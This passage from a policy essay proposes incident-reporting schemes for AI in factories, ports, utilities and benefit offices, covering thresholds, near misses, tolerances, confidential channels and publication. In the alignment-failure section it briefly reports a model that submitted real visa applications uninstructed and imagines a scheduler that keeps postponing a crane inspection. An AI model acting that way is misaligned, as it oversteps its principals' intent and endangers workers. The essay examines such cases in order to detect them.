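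Residents can't report a faulty score if they don't know that they were scored. Tsipursky, in an opinion article about Australia, argues for reporting near misses because governments usually learn about failures of automated systems from a scandal, an investigation or a court case, when people may already have lost benefits or jobs. A city could state on each decision letter that a scoring system was involved, and give the system's name and version and an address for complaints. Many complaints would be about correct refusals. The city could still use complaints to choose which files to check, as long as it also checks a random sample, because the people who complain are not typical of everyone the system scores.

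### Harm, near misses and exceeded limits

A duty to report is hard to enforce if nobody knows exactly what triggers it. The US law on cyber incidents in critical infrastructure still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years after Congress passed it (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026).

Companies also exploit gaps in definitions. Wei and Heim cite a study of state laws that exempted encrypted data from the duty to report data breaches. Some companies did not report breaches even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. States that closed this loophole had 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches. A rule that covered only "AI failures" would create a similar loophole for industrial AI, because a vendor could call its product automation and blame the accident on the operator. A safer rule would require a report whenever the system was running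 or had planned the work, and leave the cause to be investigated later. US crash reporting already takes this approach to automated driving.

Gomez and colleagues favour measurable thresholds for the severity of harm, like those in DORA's rules. These include effects on more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients, a duration of more than 24 hours, and losses above €100,000. They contrast these with the EU AI Act's undefined "serious harm" and with California's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. A threshold for water supply could use the share of customers affected. A six-hour stoppage that left a whole town without water would then count, although the Commission's draft guidance would exclude it because the pumps restarted.

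Near misses are harder to regulate because there are so many of them. In one hospital study cited by Wei and Heim, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1% caused major harm. Near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events, by another estimate. Their frequency is also the best reason to collect them, since a site might have dozens of warnings before anyone is hurt. GovAI wants to extend mandatory reporting to near misses. Wei and Heim observe that near-miss systems are usually voluntary, and that there is agreement in the literature that they should not punish people who report themselves. Gailmard and colleagues would start with a narrow duty to report severe events and use voluntary reports for the rest.

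For machines, mandatory and voluntary reporting can be combined. The provider could be required to collect and summarise forklifts' recordings of hard braking. Reporting a near miss that only a person noticed should be voluntary, because an inspector could rarely prove that somebody had failed to report it. It should also be easy to do.

The obvious objection is that the regulator would drown in trivial reports. Gailmard and colleagues warn that broad criteria can overwhelm an agency and make real dangers harder to find. The workload depends on the number of reports:

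10,000 deployments × 2 near misses a year × 15 minutes = 5,000 hours

The first sorting alone would take about three full-time staff, each working 1,700 hours a year. If one report in a hundred then needed a week's work, those 200 cases would take another 8,000 hours, or nearly five more staff. At half an hour per report, each site would spend only an hour a year on reporting, but the total across all sites would be 10,000 hours, twice the regulator's sorting time.

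But if a careless threshold made sites report every unexplained stop, and each site had two a week, first sorting alone would take 260,000 hours and about 150 staff. So the volume is manageable only if the regulator describes in advance which near misses count and providers condense machine recordings into summaries. A language model could do some of the first sorting, as one already does for the OECD's news monitor, but a person would have to check what it discarded.

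A reporting threshold based on harm or near misses will not reliably catch alignment failures. The voluntary US federal practices refer to "uninstructed" actions. As Hoefer notes, that description fits a model that submitted real visa applications, but it would not cover a port scheduler that postpones a crane's inspection because the port told it to unload ships quickly.

Gomez and colleagues have a more promising idea for such systems, although they developed it for chatbot harms. They note that some harms are continuous and have no single event to report. Fraud is also continuous, so financial firms monitor losses against a baseline and escalate when losses exceed a set tolerance. British banking supervisors likewise require firms to decide in advance how much disruption to an important service would be intolerable.

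A port could allow a cable inspection to be at most 30 days overdue. The scheduler that postponed one for eight months would have exceeded that limit after the first month, while the cable was still intact. A city could set a maximum red light for each side street, and a benefits office could limit the share of refusals that it later reverses. Before switching the system on, the operator would have to think about what its target leaves out, and doing so may be as useful as the reports.

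The method misses side effects that nobody has imagined, because nobody will have set a tolerance for them. Gomez and colleagues point out that reliable baselines require agreed categories and a lot of data. Without common definitions, they say, each developer in effect sets its own baseline. A port could similarly set a tolerance so loose that its scheduler would never exceed it.

### Separate channels for learning and for blame

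Voluntary reporting alone would probably leave large gaps. Dixon and Frase found that it had missed incidents in American healthcare. The states that adopted a common list of serious events did so in different ways, which made their data hard to combine. Mandatory reporting can produce far more reports. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that device manufacturers, which are legally required to report, supply 90% of the reports in the FDA's central database. Mandates may also change behaviour. After states required companies to report data breaches to the attorney general, identity theft complaints fell by an average of 10.1%.

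A mandate, however, won't bring in the awkward details that people share only when they feel safe. Aviation collects those through a confidential system run by NASA, which has no power over pilots' licences. US railways copied the system, again with NASA in charge, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part, according to Wei and Heim. Some withdrew because they thought it was ineffective. At that rate, about 14 of the 500 sites with the defective scoring model would join a voluntary scheme. Together they would have one or two of the 50 monthly failures, too few to reveal the defect quickly.

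Wei and Heim conclude that a single system rarely serves both learning and accountability, because the risk of a fine discourages the candour that learning requires. Two channels would avoid this conflict. Reports of serious harm would go to a regulator with enforcement powers, and reports of near misses could go to a body without them.

The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body for AI developers, makes a related distinction between incident reporting, information sharing and incident response. It warns that a mechanism that confuses the three may serve none of them well. The Forum is writing about frontier AI, but a waterworks also needs all three. If a dosing system adds too much chlorine at 3 a.m., the operator needs a phone number for someone who can help. The regulator needs a report in the following days, and every other waterworks with the same system needs a warning.

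Companies worry about liability even when no regulator is involved, because an injured person's lawyers may obtain a candid report. McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without increasing the company's liability. This may improve the company's own product, but it won't help others who use the same component unless the supplier collects the incidents.

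McGregor advises starting with AI security incidents, because governments already know how to collect security data and companies object less to it. This is sound political advice, and a government might well build useful staff and software that way. But a government that stopped there would miss most of the industrial cases, which involve no attack, such as an optimiser wearing out a pump or valid claims being refused because of a score.

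Gailmard and colleagues propose a safe harbour that would spare an organisation penalties if it reported promptly and openly and had not been wilfully negligent. GovAI suggests piloting such arrangements for frontier developers. Wei and Heim cite a survey of healthcare providers in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the courts could not obtain the reports.

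Injured people have a strong objection to this. A dockworker's family may need the port's report to show why the cable snapped, and Wei and Heim describe how manufacturers have used confidential settlements to conceal product defects. One compromise is to protect a voluntary report but not the logs, maintenance records and emails behind it. The family could still obtain the evidence, and the port could not hide a document by attaching it to a report. This wouldn't reassure every company, and some already keep fewer records because they expect to be sued, so the protection has to come with a minimum duty to keep logs.

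### A central body or the existing regulators

Dixon and Frase warn that if each sector designs its own rules, nobody will be able to combine the results. They recommend a "federated framework", in which a central authority sets minimum requirements and other agencies adapt them. CSET, the Georgetown research centre that published their proposal, then listed standard components for reports in 2025, including the type of incident, the severity of harm, technical data and the circumstances. CSET recommends publishing official reporting formats based on this list.

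Gailmard and colleagues would use existing reporting systems where possible, so that an AI failure in a medical device is reported to the FDA and one in an aircraft to the aviation system. A central AI office or a team from several agencies could flag cases that concern more than one agency. Their proposal is compatible with Dixon and Frase's framework as long as every agency uses the same core fields.

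Sector regulators are also better placed to set a threshold for degraded service. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy*, the study of India, proposes a definition of an incident that includes degraded service as well as complete failure. A telecoms regulator already knows what normal service looks like and can set a figure for degradation. A general AI agency would have to work this out separately for phone networks, cranes and sewage pumps.

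The disadvantage is fragmentation. Wei and Heim report that 22 US federal agencies have at least 45 requirements for reporting cyber incidents, some of them duplicates. A small port shouldn't have to work out which of several agencies to tell about an incident involving its scheduler. One solution is a single point of contact like the US Coast Guard's National Response Center, which takes reports of oil spills, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea and sends each to the agency responsible.

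Britain might find it easier to use sector regulators than to create a new central one, since it already leaves AI to its existing regulators. But someone would have to require them to collect the reports. In *AI incident reporting*, a paper for the British think tank Centre for Long-Term Resilience, Shaffer Shane calls the lack of an effective reporting regime a worrying gap in the country's AI regulation.

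City government is the hardest case because no safety regulator receives reports of wrong benefit decisions. An ombudsman or public auditor could receive them. Rotterdam's auditors warned about the city's welfare model, but Australia's Ombudsman missed the legal flaw in Robodebt. Whoever receives the reports needs the power to obtain the model and the legal advice behind it, and enough independence to publish embarrassing findings.

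### Investigation and publication

Dixon and Frase, CSET and GovAI all recommend independent investigation of significant incidents. The usual model is the US National Transportation Safety Board, which lets outside parties take part in its investigations. According to Wei and Heim, companies are more willing to cooperate because taking part gives them access to the findings.

A new AI agency could not investigate every torn conveyor belt. Workplace inspectors already visit the sites of fatal accidents, so it would be more practical for them to lead those cases and borrow a specialist to examine the software. Pooled reports could also justify an investigation, because fifty small failures from one model may deserve more attention than one expensive failure, even if none of the fifty would justify an investigation alone.

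Specialists will be scarce, and many will work for AI companies. Matias and Zhang call for strong standards for documenting and minimising conflicts of interest, and note that no standards exist yet for analysing an AI incident after it happens. Universities could supply some of the expertise. Gailmard and colleagues describe RADAR, a partnership between academics and drug regulators that began in 1998. RADAR found harmful reactions to cancer drugs and anticoagulants that clinical trials and routine monitoring had missed.

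GovAI's seven recommendations are for frontier developers, but most of them have a counterpart in a factory or town hall.

| GovAI's recommendation | In a factory or town hall |
|---|---|
| Report near misses | Machines record the common ones, and people report the rest voluntarily |
| Include training, evaluation and internal use | Include pilots, such as Amsterdam's three-month trial of a welfare model |
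| Investigate serious cases independently | Accident inspectors or public auditors lead, with borrowed specialists |
| Make it easier to attribute an agent's actions | Logs separate the software's commands from those of staff |
| Specify which data developers must preserve | The provider keeps most of it, since a small site may be unable to |
| Pilot safe harbours | Include sites and their workers as well as developers |
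| Plan fixes, check them and share the lessons | The fix has to reach every site, including those without a service contract |

The last row may be the hardest in practice. A frontier developer can update its own service overnight, but a pump controller may be in a locked cabinet, and its owner may have let the maintenance contract lapse years ago.

Companies and governments sometimes resist publication on security grounds, and some details do need protection. If a port's scheduler accepts commands without a password, announcing it would help attackers. Software companies handle this through coordinated disclosure, which means fixing a weakness before describing it in public. The same delay would be hard to justify for a signal controller that keeps traffic on a side street waiting for six minutes, because an attacker gains nothing from knowing about it and 30 other junctions may have the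 same problem. Wei and Heim similarly distinguish security weaknesses, which are risky to publicise, from safety hazards, which people need to share in order to learn from them.

Complete secrecy would be unusual, since all 11 reporting systems that Gailmard and colleagues examined, mostly American and government-run, allow some public access. Researchers have used the FDA's public database to look for unsuspected dangerous drug interactions. For AI, publishing the product and version would matter more than naming the site, and leaving out the site's name would make a town less afraid to report. The published totals also need a measure of use beside them, as Gailmard and colleagues acknowledge.

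### A minimum design

The steps below combine the parts of these proposals that seem most useful for factories, ports, utilities and town halls. The first three could reveal the defect in the 500-site example. Step 4 addresses alignment failures most directly, and it has been tried the least.

1. **List the sites and measure use.** Each provider keeps a list of where it has supplied each version and publishes a yearly total of hours or decisions. Integrators tell component makers which products contain their models. This is largely untested for embedded AI. Even the US crash rules for automated vehicles don't require companies to report mileage.

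2. **Give sites a short duty.** A site tells its supplier about any injury, major disruption or confirmed wrong decision in which the system may have played a part. The supplier passes it up the chain. American hospitals already have a comparable duty for medical devices, but it is untested for small warehouses and town halls.

3. **Make the provider combine the reports.** It notifies the sector regulator of serious harm within days and adds the cause later. It also reports any group of smaller failures that share a cause and together pass the threshold. Reporting in two stages has precedents in other safety rules, and European financial firms must combine their own related incidents. Combining reports from hundreds of unrelated sites is untested.

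4. **Set limits before switching the system on.** The site writes down tolerances for what the system's target leaves out, such as the longest delay to an inspection. Exceeding one counts as a near miss. Financial firms have experience with tolerances, but nobody appears to have tried this with industrial optimisers.

5. **Open a confidential channel.** Workers and residents can report to a body that has no power to punish them, and a regulator can't base a penalty on an honest report of a near miss. Aviation has decades of success with this. The railways' low participation shows that copying the design isn't enough, and the approach is untested for benefit decisions.

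6. **Use one entrance and one set of core fields.** A single contact point sends each report to the right sector regulator, and a small central team receives a copy so that it can look for the same model in different industries. The Coast Guard's centre shows that such routing can work. A shared format for AI incidents still has to prove itself in use.

7. **Investigate the worst cases and the largest groups.** Independent investigators can demand logs, earlier versions of the model and its stated objective. Transport provides strong evidence for independent investigation, though investigators have little experience of tracing an accident to a badly chosen target.

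8. **Publish by product and version.** The central team releases the findings with the measure of use from step 1, leaves out the names of sites, and withholds security weaknesses until the provider has fixed them. Drug safety and cybersecurity both offer long experience of publication. It is untested whether a warning would reach the owner of a ten-year-old pump controller, so the provider should have to contact every site on its list and record which ones have installed the fix.
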